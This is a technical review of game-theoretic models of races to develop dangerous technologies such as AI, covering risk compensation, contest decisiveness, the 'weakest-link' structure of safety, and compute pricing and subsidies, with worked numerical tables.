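*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a technology that could harm both of them. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a less capable version that it understands better. Versions can differ in their operating rules as well as their design. President Eisenhower, for example, let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons on their own authority if the Soviet Union invaded, which made the weapons more useful in a war and an accidental war more likely. Jensen and colleagues distinguish this kind of performance, which depends on how a developer deploys a system, from the performance a developer gains from computing power.

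Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and after every period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. At level 3 it has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely. Below level 3, a state that deploys the most capable version it knows faces a probability f of disaster, the full-deployment risk. The risk is lower if it deploys a version one level below its knowledge. A state at level 1 has no less capable version to deploy, so it must either wait or run the full risk.

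In the main example of Stafford and colleagues, each attempt has these possible results:

| Choice | Win | Disaster | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, most capable version | 95% − f | f | 5% |
| Level 2, safer version | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Level 1, only version | 50% − f | f | 50% |

If both states deploy, the more capable version goes first, and the other follows only if nothing happens. If the versions are equally capable, a coin toss decides the order. Each period, a state has a 25 percent chance of moving up a level. The payoffs are the usual ones.

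### A more dangerous technology and a safer race

The race starts with a leader at level 2 and a laggard at level 1, and enmity is 0.3. If the full-deployment risk is below about 17 percent, both states immediately deploy the most capable version they have. The leader could choose its safer version, but the laggard would then have an even chance of going first and either winning or causing a disaster. The leader prefers to end the race before that can happen.

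Above about 17 percent, the laggard finds deploying too dangerous and waits. The leader no longer needs to beat the laggard to deployment, so it switches to its safer version. If the laggard catches up, though, both states still deploy fully. Above about 20 percent, even tied states choose the safer version. The leader then has less to fear from the laggard catching up, so it also waits, hoping to master the technology before anyone deploys it.

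Total risk therefore falls at each threshold. With the parameters that Stafford and colleagues use, the probability that the race ends in disaster works out as follows:

| Full-deployment risk f | Total risk, e = 0.3 | Total risk, e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 16% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 18% | 9.4% | 19.3% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 26.7% |
| 32% | 3.7% | 11.3% |
| 40% | 3.7% | 8.1% |

At the lower level of enmity, raising f from 16 to 18 percent cuts the total risk almost in half. In the same table, safety research can also backfire. If it reduces f from 25 to 16 percent, the total risk rises from 4 to 17 percent, because both states start using a technology they had avoided. Further research lowers the total again, but never back to 4 percent, because in the model the most capable version can't be safer than the cautious one, which has a 5 percent risk.

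Making the cautious version safer works much better. Suppose f is 16 percent and researchers cut the cautious version's risk from 5 to 2 percent. The laggard is then willing to wait, the leader uses the cautious version, and the total risk falls from 17 to 5 percent. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes do more good by working on a less potent version of a technology, so that states substitute it for a riskier one. They also suggest holding back some safety results until the research can reduce the danger substantially. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have refrained from fielding for fear of terrible mistakes. Partial progress on safety could persuade governments to deploy them while the remaining risk is still large.

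When enmity is 0.6, losing is worse, so states accept more danger before they hold back. The thresholds rise to about 31 and 34 percent, and the leader never waits, even when f is very high. The total risk peaks at about 33 percent instead of 18 percent. But the same research, which reduces f from 25 to 16 percent, now lowers the total risk from 27 to 17 percent, because the rivals were already deploying fully. Stafford and colleagues conclude that safety advances are more likely to reduce the danger when enmity is high, although high enmity never makes a race safer.

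These figures describe the safest equilibrium, but sometimes there are others. At f = 25 percent and e = 0.3, tied states might each deploy fully because they expect the other to, which would make the total risk 10 percent instead of 4. The fall at the first threshold depends less on which equilibrium occurs, because the laggard waits in every equilibrium of the kind studied once f exceeds about 19 percent. The jumps are sudden partly because states have only a few versions to choose from, so they can't respond to a small improvement by taking slightly more risk.

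Stafford and colleagues still find this pattern if a disaster harms only the state that causes it, if no level of knowledge is completely safe, or if more than two states compete. Similarly, Gan reports that in Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race towards a rising safety threshold, low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out.

### A laggard with little to lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, a smaller lead can only make the leader less safe. By contrast, Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer, because a laggard may gamble while it is behind and become careful once it catches up.

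This happens with the parameters for a slower race, in which full deployment has an 11 percent risk, the safer version has a 1 percent risk, and states have only a 1 percent chance of gaining a level each period. Suppose an attempt with the less capable technology ends the race 14 percent of the time. A laggard that fully deploys it has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. A state that has caught up can use the safer version, which has a 13 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of disaster.

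| Enmity | Total risk with a leader and a laggard | Total risk when tied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.9, a disaster is only 0.1 worse than losing. For a laggard that otherwise expects to lose, an 11 percent chance of disaster lowers its expected payoff by about 0.011, while a 3 percent chance of winning raises it by 0.027. At an enmity of 0.5, the same chance of disaster lowers the payoff by 0.055 and the chance of winning raises it by only 0.015, so the laggard waits. At 0.1, no state deploys until one has mastered the technology.

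The laggard's recklessness matters here because it can cause a disaster before the leader wins, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model only the winner can cause one. If the laggard's technology is too poor to give it a realistic chance of success, it won't gamble at any level of enmity.

This would imply that outsiders could make some races safer by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues are wary of this advice and think reducing enmity may work better. The behavioural evidence is also limited, since falling behind had only a weak effect in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han.

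### The safety-performance tradeoff

The other model lets teams adjust safety and performance smoothly. Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe set it out in a working paper in August 2022, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains it through a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it. The puzzle is why the systems in use a few years later are as risky as before.

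The model starts from a frontier, a curve that gives the highest performance a team can reach at each level of safety. A safety insight shifts the curve, making a system with the same performance safer. But a team can move along the new curve and accept some of the old risk in exchange for a more capable system. If its rivals do this, it has a strong reason to do the same.

A simple race shows how the whole gain can disappear. Suppose the frontier is

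s = 1 − p/A,

where A is the performance of a team that takes no precautions. Two equal teams compete at full enmity in a ratio contest with m = 1, so team 1 expects

p₁/(p₁ + p₂) × (1 − p₁/A).

Each team raises its performance until the percentage gain in its chance of winning equals the percentage loss of safety. When both teams have the same performance p, this means

1/(2p) = 1/(A − p),

which gives p = A/3 and s = 2/3. The safety level doesn't depend on A. If an insight doubles A, both teams double their performance, the odds between them stay even, and the chance of disaster is still one third. Lower enmity makes the teams safer, with s = 0.8 at an enmity of 0.5, but the insight still changes nothing.

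What stops this is a performance boundary, a level beyond which more performance is prohibitively costly whatever the team does about safety. Once teams reach it, they can't spend further insights on performance, so all the benefit goes into safety. The next table puts the boundary at p = 1 and adds a difference-form contest with m = 3, chosen so that both races start at the same point:

| A | Performance, ratio form | Safety, ratio form | Performance, difference form | Safety, difference form |
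|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 67% | 0.33 | 67% |
| 1.33 | 0.44 | 67% | 0.67 | 50% |
| 1.67 | 0.56 | 67% | 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 67% | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 1 | 75% |

In the difference contest, small insights make the race more dangerous at first, and an insight has to triple A before the teams are as safe as they were without it. Small insights have no effect on safety in the ratio contest until A reaches 3. One more unit of performance improves a team's odds by the same amount in the difference contest however capable both teams already are, but by less and less in the ratio contest as they become more capable.

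Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Trager, considers such a rise in total risk an edge case that is highly unlikely to apply in practice. It occurs only if the insight improves safety at every level of performance and the contest has a particular functional form, the difference form. The group considers both conditions restrictive. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, risk rises over a wide range of parameters. The menu of versions probably explains much of the difference, since a state that can choose only between a cautious version and a much riskier one may overreact to a small improvement. Of the two conditions, the one on the insight seems harder to meet, because the difference form is one of the two standard kinds of contest.

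Armstrong and colleagues' tax doesn't meet that requirement. If performance is c − τs, the frontier is s = (c − p)/τ, so a lower τ adds the most safety to systems with low performance. It adds nothing to a system that takes no precautions, whose performance remains c. In the same two-team race, halving τ doubles safety under either form of contest, up to full safety, and performance doesn't change. Raising A instead adds more safety to high-performance systems than to low-performance ones. Whether cheaper safety leads to more risk therefore depends on which systems it makes safer, and writing the tax as a subtraction determines the answer in advance.

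The web app includes this case, in which an insight that doesn't scale with performance reduces risk, and two others. Improving only the leader's safety can help, as it did in the subtractive model. Helping the laggard can also reduce risk if the leader is already at the performance boundary.

### Why most compensation is partial

*Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows that the effect can occur without a rival. A single lab chooses the capability p of the system it deploys. The system is safe with probability exp[−p/R], where R is the amount of safety research that others have done. If it is safe, the lab gets p + u, where u is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The lab does best by choosing p = R − u, or by deploying nothing dangerous if R is below u.

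At u = 0, the probability of survival is 37 percent regardless of the amount of research. At u = 1, more research lowers it, from 100 percent at R = 1 to 61 percent at R = 2 and 47 percent at R = 4. A performance boundary reverses this too, and if p can't exceed 3, survival rises again to 69 percent at R = 8. Aircraft seem to have followed a similar path. Nobody would fly if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early safety improvements must have increased the number of deaths by making people willing to fly. Once flying was common, further improvements made it much safer, since passengers gain very little from a more reckless flight.

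The post nevertheless argues that compensation is usually only partial. Most studies of safety improvements find some reduction in harm. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset the safety features of new cars, but many later studies of other activities, and some of driving, found little or no compensation. The evidence for large compensation is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where driving slightly faster can greatly improve the chance of winning. Ordinary road safety is therefore a poor guide to a close race between AI developers. Compensation also takes time, so a safety measure reduces risk until people adjust, but the delay makes the eventual effect harder to measure.

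For AI, the main disagreement is over how much developers are holding back. A commenter on the post saw no "meaningful restraint" in the industry and thought it plausible that there never would be. In that case, developers would already be at the boundary, and safety work would simply make their systems safer. The post's author agreed that safety concerns were not constraining developers much at the time, but expected this to change if systems came to offer both enormous benefits and large risks. Training on human feedback may already have had a mild version of this effect, because it made language models more reliable, which could have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable ones. None of these race models estimates how strong the effect is in AI development, though calibrated models followed in 2026.

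A developer may also reject a safety measure for reasons unrelated to performance. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* says that lost usefulness helps predict whether a measure is politically feasible but may not be the biggest factor. If a company refuses a precaution because of internal politics, even though it would lose little usefulness, reducing that loss further may increase neither safety nor risk.

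Regulators could prevent compensation by combining safety requirements with a cap on capability, one of the options suggested in the forum post. Requirements alone can backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In this model, this can happen when a weak safety standard applies only to the specialists. Suitable standards for both sides can raise safety and performance together, because each side can then rely on the other to do its part.

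## How much a small lead decides, 2022 to 2025

If the best performer always wins, a team that gives up even a little performance for safety can lose the race. If luck also matters, the same sacrifice lowers the team's chances only slightly, so it can be more careful. Two races can therefore end with very different levels of safety, even if safety reduces performance at the same rate in both.

### Adding luck to the subtractive race

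Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the race of Armstrong and colleagues. Two states draw their capabilities at random, and performance is still capability minus safety, but each state's chance of winning now depends on the gap in performance, through a difference-form contest with decisiveness m. Capability here runs from 0 to 1 and full safety lowers performance by τ, which keeps the tax comparable with earlier figures. At m = 5, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time.

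Suppose neither state knows any capabilities. The gain from cutting safety balances the cost as in the 2013 model, except that a small cut ε now raises a state's chance of winning by τεD instead of τε. D is the average effect of one more unit of performance on that chance. Both states therefore choose

s = 1/(2τeD),

up to a maximum of 1. For evenly spread capabilities, D works out as

D = (2/m) log[(1 + exp[m])/2] − 1.

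D is close to 0 when luck decides almost everything, and it approaches 1 as luck disappears. At D = 1 the formula becomes 1/(2τe), the 2013 result for two teams. At full enmity, it gives these safety levels:

| Decisiveness m | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Safety, τ = 1 | Safety, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.58 | 0.29 |
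| No luck | 100% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

At m = 1, both states still choose full safety at taxes up to about 2.1, so a tax of 2 is harmless. When the better performer always wins, that limit falls to about 0.5, and a tax of 2 leads to a 75 percent risk of disaster.

### Decisiveness as a multiplier of the tax

In a difference-form contest, moving from no safety to full safety divides a team's odds of winning by exp[mτ]. A tax of 0.5 at m = 10 therefore hurts as much as a tax of 5 at m = 1. If two teams are equally capable and both know it, each chooses

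s = 2/(mτe),

again up to 1, so halving decisiveness does exactly as much good as halving the tax.

For unequal teams, m multiplies the leader's advantage as well as the tax. Take the familiar example with a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and a tax of 1, in which the leader chose a safety level of 0.4. With luck added, the equilibrium changes as follows:

| Decisiveness m | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Leader wins | Disaster risk |
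|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 65% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 60% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 69% | 51% |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% | 64% |
| 40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 90% | 67% |
| No luck | 0.40 | 0.20 | 100% | 60% |

Most of the increase in risk happens between m = 3 and m = 10. At very high m the risk falls a little, because the leader can rely on its lead and no longer has to guard against bad luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same slight decline in their simulations with public capabilities.

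The multiplier also appears in the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which states either pause or race. Their parameter σ equals 1/m, and racing multiplies a state's odds of beating a pausing rival by exp[0.15/σ], which is 4.5 at σ = 0.1 and 2.1 at σ = 0.2. When the states are equally capable and losing safely is worth nothing to them, a joint pause is stable at σ = 0.1 only if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. At σ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.76 times.

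In Roussel and colleagues' formula, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much the winner depends on luck. They interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but a state that doubted whether anyone could win might behave differently.

Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that m is hard to measure and turn to the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much better what a bomb would take. The United States then spent heavily on the project and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it could ignite the atmosphere. This fits the idea that people take more risk once they know how effort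 turns into success. But it is weak evidence, because the United States had meanwhile entered the war, which made losing more dangerous, and because the later drop in publishing is a sign of secrecy rather than carelessness.

### Does luck make openness safer?

Emery-Xu and colleagues' best-known result is about what states know about each other. In their main example, where the tax is 0.69 and enmity is 0.9, the risk of disaster without luck is 49 percent whether knowledge of capabilities is private or public. With luck, they report that public knowledge is riskier when m is above about 8.6 (6 on their own scale) and private knowledge is riskier below that. They reason that as luck grows, two states that can see they are level quickly become careful, while a state that knows only its own capability responds more slowly. They conclude that states should be open about their capabilities while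 a technology is still uncertain.

This reversal does not hold. The formula for private knowledge calculates each state's chance of winning from capabilities, but the contest compares performances, which lie closer together because stronger states also choose more safety. The two give the same chance of winning only when there is no luck. If all states have the same capability, they have nothing to learn about each other, so safety should not depend on who knows what. Yet at full enmity, the formulas for no knowledge and public knowledge both give 2/(mτ), while the formula for private knowledge gives 1.4/(mτ).

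Solving the private case numerically, with the contest as Emery-Xu and colleagues define it, changes the comparison:

| Decisiveness m | Public knowledge | Private knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 18% | about 12% |
| 7.2 | 39% | about 30% |
| No luck | 49% | 49% |

At m = 7.2 the paper's formula gives a risk of 40 percent for private knowledge, just above the public figure, which is why the lines cross in its chart. The corrected risk is well below the public figure, so in this example luck makes private knowledge safer than public knowledge. The earlier qualification to the 2013 model, that luck favours openness even between bitter rivals, therefore loses its support. Complete ignorance is still safest, with a risk of about 1 percent at m = 7.2.

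### When the loser's safety counts too

In the extension in which the loser's safety also matters, Emery-Xu and colleagues put a weight of γ on the winner's safety and 1 − γ on the loser's. When neither state knows any capabilities, the safety level becomes

s = [γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)] / (2τeD).

At full enmity, equal weights halve the value of this formula. With a tax of 1 and m = 2, the safety level falls from its maximum of 1 to 0.58, so the risk of disaster rises from zero to 42 percent.

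Emery-Xu and colleagues find in simulations that giving the loser more weight raises the risk under public knowledge as well. The effects also reinforce each other, so even modest enmity can make a race extremely dangerous when decisiveness is high and both states' safety matters. In another extension, the state less concerned about disasters cuts more corners, and its rival responds by lowering its own safety.

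### The loosest system sets the danger

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, takes this influence to its limit. Each of n players decides how loosely to restrict its own system, for example how much an AI may do independently. A looser system is stronger, and with looseness x₁ player 1 wins a ratio-form contest with probability

x₁ᵐ / (x₁ᵐ + ... + xₙᵐ).

Every player deploys its system, and catastrophe follows if any system is looser than some unknown threshold. If the loosest system is safe, all the others are too. The probability of catastrophe, F(x), therefore depends only on the highest level of looseness, x, that any player chooses.

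Safety thus behaves like what Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, called a weakest-link public good, where the smallest contribution determines how much everybody gets. Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about such goods, since nobody can rely on others to make up for a low contribution. Polborn shows that a contest for a prize removes much of the reason for that optimism.

Suppose one player chooses a looseness of 5 and another chooses 8. The first will move up to 8, because this improves its chance of winning without adding to the danger, which the other player's system already determines. The same argument applies to any player with less than the highest looseness, so in every equilibrium in pure strategies (without randomising) all players choose the same looseness, however much they differ in caution.

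Going beyond the common level adds danger. The player most tempted to do it is the most reckless one, which values the prize most relative to avoiding catastrophe. The others are content to stay at the common level if that player is, and they follow if it goes higher, so only its preferences matter.

Maximum looseness is always an equilibrium alongside the lower-risk ones, because a player that restrains itself while others don't loses ground and prevents nothing. Polborn follows Hirshleifer in treating the safest equilibrium as the natural outcome, and notes that players would reach it if they moved one after another.

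The result depends on players being able to loosen restrictions for free and on all systems sharing one threshold. If building a stronger system costs money, players who care much less about the prize may stay below the top. If each system could fail independently, a cautious player would add to the danger by loosening its restrictions, so it might hold back.

### The condition for restraint

If losing safely is worth 0, catastrophe −1 and winning V, then V is the size of the prize relative to the loss from catastrophe. V equals e/(1 − e), where e is enmity. A prize of 0.1 corresponds to an enmity of 0.09, and a prize of 10 to an enmity of 0.91.

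Suppose all players have the same looseness x and the most reckless one considers going 1 percent further. Its chance of winning would rise by m(n − 1)/n² percentage points, each worth a hundredth of V. But the probability of survival would fall by E percent, where E is what Polborn calls the survival elasticity. A catastrophe would cost the player 1 plus the V/n it could otherwise expect to win. The player therefore stays at x only if

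E ≥ m(n − 1)V / [n(n + V)].

If F(x) rises in proportion to x, then E is simply the odds of catastrophe, F/(1 − F). In the safest equilibrium, E just equals the right-hand side. With m = 1, this gives:

| Players | Required E, V = 0.1 | Catastrophe risk, V = 0.1 | Required E, V = 10 | Catastrophe risk, V = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.024 | 2.3% | 0.42 | 29.4% |
| 3 | 0.022 | 2.1% | 0.51 | 33.9% |
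| 4 | 0.018 | 1.8% | 0.54 | 34.9% |
| 5 | 0.016 | 1.5% | 0.53 | 34.8% |

A cautious player with V = 0.1 ends up with 2.3 percent against a rival like itself, but against a reckless player with V = 10 it ends up with that player's 29.4 percent.

These figures assume that a perfectly safe system has no strength, which is equivalent to a proportional drag with a tax size of 1. For a smaller tax τ, the safety level is 1/[τ(1 + K)], up to a maximum of 1, where K is the required E. Two players with V = 10 then choose full safety if the tax is below 0.71 at m = 1, but only if it is below 0.44 at m = 3. As in the difference-form contest, players who would choose full safety under a given tax can choose less when the race is more decisive.

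High decisiveness (m) can outweigh even a strong fear of catastrophe. With m = 30 and a prize worth a tenth of what they stand to lose (V = 0.1), two players run a 42 percent risk of catastrophe. When m is large enough, players exercise no restraint.

The condition is necessary but not always sufficient, because it only rules out gains from small changes. With five players, V = 0.1 and m = 30, it allows a risk of 32 percent, which is the value Polborn plots. But a player could then gain by jumping about 6 percent beyond the others and becoming the likely winner, so this is not an equilibrium. The safest actual equilibrium has a risk of 38 percent. In the table with m = 1, no player would gain from such a jump.

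Decisiveness has the same effect in a race that unfolds over time. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each see immediately when the other stops. The hazard rate depends only on the most advanced technology either firm has. In one example, a difference-form contest determines how the firms split a market. The upper limit on how long they keep developing rises from 1.0 to 3.5 time units as decisiveness increases from 0 to 1, and to 5.5 at a decisiveness of 3.

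### Whether two players are the worst case

Polborn stresses that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more reduces recklessness. The table supports this for the small prize, but for the large prize the risk is highest with four players. Going from two players to three lowers the risk only if V is below 1, a condition Polborn's proof also requires.

Polborn considers that a mild requirement, since a player with V = 1 would accept a coin toss between the prize and catastrophe. This seems reasonable if catastrophe means human extinction. But Polborn also uses the term for lesser harms, such as AI replacing most jobs very quickly, and a state or company might well value winning more than avoiding those.

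In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually mean more danger. The two models differ both in their contest and in what causes a disaster, so it helps to change one at a time. If Polborn's contest stays the same but only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, the safest equilibrium has E = me(n − 1)/n, which always grows with n. With m = 1 again, the risks become:

| Players | Only the winner's system counts, V = 0.1 | Only the winner's system counts, V = 10 |
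|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3% | 31.3% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 42.1% |

The disagreement comes from the disaster rule, not the contest. When the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's system, a player's carelessness hurts that player only if it wins, which happens less often in a larger field. When the risk depends on the least safe system, a player that takes more risk than the others bears the full danger whether or not it wins, and taking still more risk is less likely to beat four rivals than one. A large prize weakens this effect because a player in a crowded field expects a smaller share of it and so has less to lose.

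Roussel and colleagues' expectation that more states would leave less room for a moratorium therefore fits their model, in which the winner's safety determines the risk. Bueno de Mesquita, Polborn and colleagues also find that more firms add danger, but in their model this happens because the firms divide a fixed pool of resources.

Even where Polborn's result holds, it applies only to comparisons between groups whose most reckless members are equally reckless. A new player may be more reckless than any existing one. If a third player with V = 1 joins two players with V = 0.1, the risk at m = 1 rises from 2.3 to 14.3 percent. Adding players makes it more likely that at least one cares little about catastrophe, and one such player is enough to raise the risk.

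## Safety and speed drawn from one budget, 2023 to 2026

Most of the models described so far contain a number that fixes how much performance or speed a team gives up for safety. In budget models, the tradeoff instead arises because a chip that runs safety experiments can't train a stronger system at the same time. The opportunity cost of safety is whatever else the chip could have done. Its size depends on how much computing power, or compute, a developer has, which in turn depends on the price of compute and the number of firms that share it.

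### Buying compute and splitting it

Jensen and colleagues let each firm buy as much compute as it likes at a price r per unit (no longer the discount rate). The firm uses x units to improve performance and y units to improve safety. Its performance is

p = Bx^β,

and the odds that its system causes no disaster are

s/(1 − s) = Ay^α / p^θ.

A and B measure how productive the firm is at each task. The exponents give the effects of small changes:

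- One percent more safety compute raises the odds of safety by α percent.
- One percent more performance compute raises performance by β percent.
- One percent more performance lowers the odds of safety by θ percent.

Jensen and colleagues interpret a high θ as a large safety tax. At θ = 0, safety still uses compute, but a stronger system is no harder to make safe than a weaker one. For products such as driverless cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe, θ could be negative.

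They chose these formulas because neural network performance tends to grow as a power of compute. There is much less evidence that safety grows in the same way, and it comes from a few benchmarks.

Each firm wins with a probability proportional to its performance (the ratio form with m = 1). A safe win is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −d. These payoffs are equivalent to an enmity of 1/(1 + d). Each firm also pays for its compute. Jensen and colleagues solve the model under two rules, one in which every firm can cause a disaster independently and one in which only the winner can.

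### When expensive compute makes a race safer

Putting the formula for performance into the one for safety gives

s/(1 − s) = (A/B^θ) × y^α / x^(θβ).

If a firm multiplies both x and y by c, its odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). They fall if θβ is greater than α, that is, if

θ > α/β.

If α = β = 0.5, the threshold is 1. A firm that quadruples both kinds of compute doubles its performance. Initial safety odds of 9 to 1, a 90 percent chance, fall to 4.5 to 1 at θ = 2, stay at 9 to 1 at θ = 1 and rise to about 13 to 1 at θ = 0.5.

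This calculation keeps the split between x and y fixed, whereas firms choose their split. For two identical firms the conclusion is the same. Suppose that only the winner can cause a disaster. One percent more safety compute raises s by α(1 − s) percent. The firm wins half the time, and avoiding a disaster when it wins is worth 1/e, so in equilibrium it spends

αs(1 − s)/(2e)

on safety. One percent more performance compute raises its chance of winning by β/4 percentage points but makes its system less safe, so it spends

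βs[1/4 − θ(1 − s)/(2e)]

on performance. Neither amount contains the price. If compute becomes cheaper and safety stays the same, firms spend the same money as before and get proportionally more of both kinds of compute. The extra compute then raises or lowers the odds of safety, depending on whether θ is below or above α/β.

Jensen and colleagues find the same condition under both disaster rules. They checked it by solving the model for many parameter values, but the argument above proves it for identical firms under the winner-only rule whenever α is at most 1. They state the condition backwards in the paper's introduction but correctly in the abstract and main text.

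The next table uses an enmity of 0.5 and α = β = 0.5, with A set so that the risk of disaster is 10 percent at a price of 1:

| Price of compute | Risk, θ = 0.5 | Risk, θ = 1 | Risk, θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.1% | 10% | 7.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 7.0% | 10% | 12.0% |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 10% | 13.8% |
| Almost free | 0% | 10% | 16.7% |

Even large price changes have moderate effects. When θ is above the threshold, the risk also cannot exceed e/(2θ), because firms eventually hold back performance that would make their own systems too dangerous. This limit falls as θ rises, to 12.5 percent at θ = 2. In the subtractive model a heavier tax makes teams less safe, but here a higher θ also discourages firms from seeking performance, because each gain reduces safety more.

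Nobody seems to have measured θ for AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they grow. They treat it as a case in which cheaper compute might raise safety. At most, the finding suggests that α and β are similar, which would put the threshold near 1. It doesn't show whether θ is above or below 1.

### A tax that depends on the size of the firm

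At β = 0.5, a firm that moves a fifth of its compute from performance to safety loses 11 percent of its performance, however much compute it has. In this sense the budget produces a proportional drag. But firms of different sizes may need to give up different shares to reach the same safety level:

| θ | Share needed for safety, small firm | Share needed with 16 times the compute | Performance lost, small firm | Performance lost, large firm |
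|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 5% | 11% | 3% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 11% | 11% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 45% | 11% | 26% |

The budget form is a proportional drag only when θ equals α/β. Below that value, the richer firm loses a smaller percentage of its performance to safety than the poorer firm does, and its lead grows if both firms aim for the same safety level. Above it, the richer firm loses a larger percentage and its lead shrinks. Whether θ is above or below α/β also determines whether cheap compute is dangerous.

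### Helping one firm

If only one firm gets cheaper compute, it gains a lead as well as resources. Continuing the example with θ = 1.5:

| Discounted price | Risk if both firms pay it | Risk if only one firm pays it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 10.2% |
| 0.01 | 13.8% | 7.6% |

A 70 percent discount on compute for one firm makes the race slightly more dangerous. A 99 percent discount makes it safer, because the firm now wins about 80 percent of the time and can put more of its compute into safety. Jensen and colleagues find the same dip and recovery in safety unless θ is low. In the limit, making compute nearly free for one firm removes the danger, provided that the firms lose something in a disaster. This result assumes a fixed prize. If a firm also benefits from performance itself, it has a reason to keep improving its system after its rivals have given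 up.

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's own summary of the paper, explains that a small advantage can be worse than none because the firm slightly behind may give up safety to catch up. Jensen doubts that price changes alone are a promising policy and prefers discounts for firms that pass a safety audit.

If a government can afford only a moderate subsidy, it has to choose whom to help. Suppose one firm is better at turning compute into performance. When θ is high, subsidising that firm is safer than subsidising its rival, because it relieves the competitive pressure on the likely winner, but subsidising neither may be safer still. In an example where the better firm is twice as productive and the subsidy halves the price, subsidising neither is safest at the highest values of θ, and subsidising only the more productive firm is best at moderately high values.

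When θ is low, which firm to subsidise depends on who can cause a disaster. Both firms are willing to invest in safety, but subsidising the stronger one leaves the weaker one further behind and pushes it to cut corners on safety. If every firm can cause a disaster, that recklessness matters even when the weaker firm loses, so subsidising the weaker firm is better. If only the winner can cause one, subsidising the stronger firm is better whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case where performance makes safety harder.

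The model gives only limited support for subsidising the more safety-conscious firm. Jensen and colleagues first define a safety-conscious firm as one that believes A is low, meaning that safety is hard to achieve. In one of their examples, a firm that correctly believes A is 10 competes with a firm that believes it is higher. If the second firm is only somewhat too optimistic, subsidising the optimistic firm can be safer. If it thinks safety is trivially easy, subsidising the careful firm is always better when only the winner can cause a disaster, but not always when both firms can, probably because the overconfident firm remains a danger even if it loses.

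A firm could also be more safety-conscious than its rival because it thinks a disaster would be worse. In many of these cases, subsidising the *less* careful firm is safer. A subsidy to the careful firm pressures its rival into taking more risk. The careful firm responds less to the same pressure, so subsidising its rival does less harm. The rival's new lead also lets it spend more on safety.

| Claim | Every firm can cause a disaster | Only the winner can |
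|---|---|---|
| More expensive compute makes identical firms safer | If θ > α/β | If θ > α/β |
| A large enough subsidy to one firm removes the danger | Yes | Yes |
| It is better to subsidise the more productive firm than its rival | If θ is high | If θ > −1 |
| It is better to subsidise a firm that finds safety far harder than its rival does | Not always | Yes |

The two results that hold under both rules are the hardest to use. Applying the first requires an estimate of θ, and applying the second may require an enormous subsidy. A government would most need advice on which firm to support with a modest sum, but the answer depends on an unknown fact about AI disasters.

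### Dividing a fixed pool

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first but leaves it fewer resources for safety. More safety lowers the risk of "doom", their word for an existential catastrophe, but delays AGI.

They find that splitting the industry among more firms increases total speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives, even if the industry's total resources stay the same. The ratio contest suggests this may be because a firm gains more from speed when it has more rivals to take chances from. If one of two equal firms becomes 1 percent faster, its chance of winning rises by half a percent. With five equal firms, it rises by 0.8 percent. The damage to the firm's own safety is the same in both cases, so every firm moves resources from safety to speed, although they can't all improve their chances.

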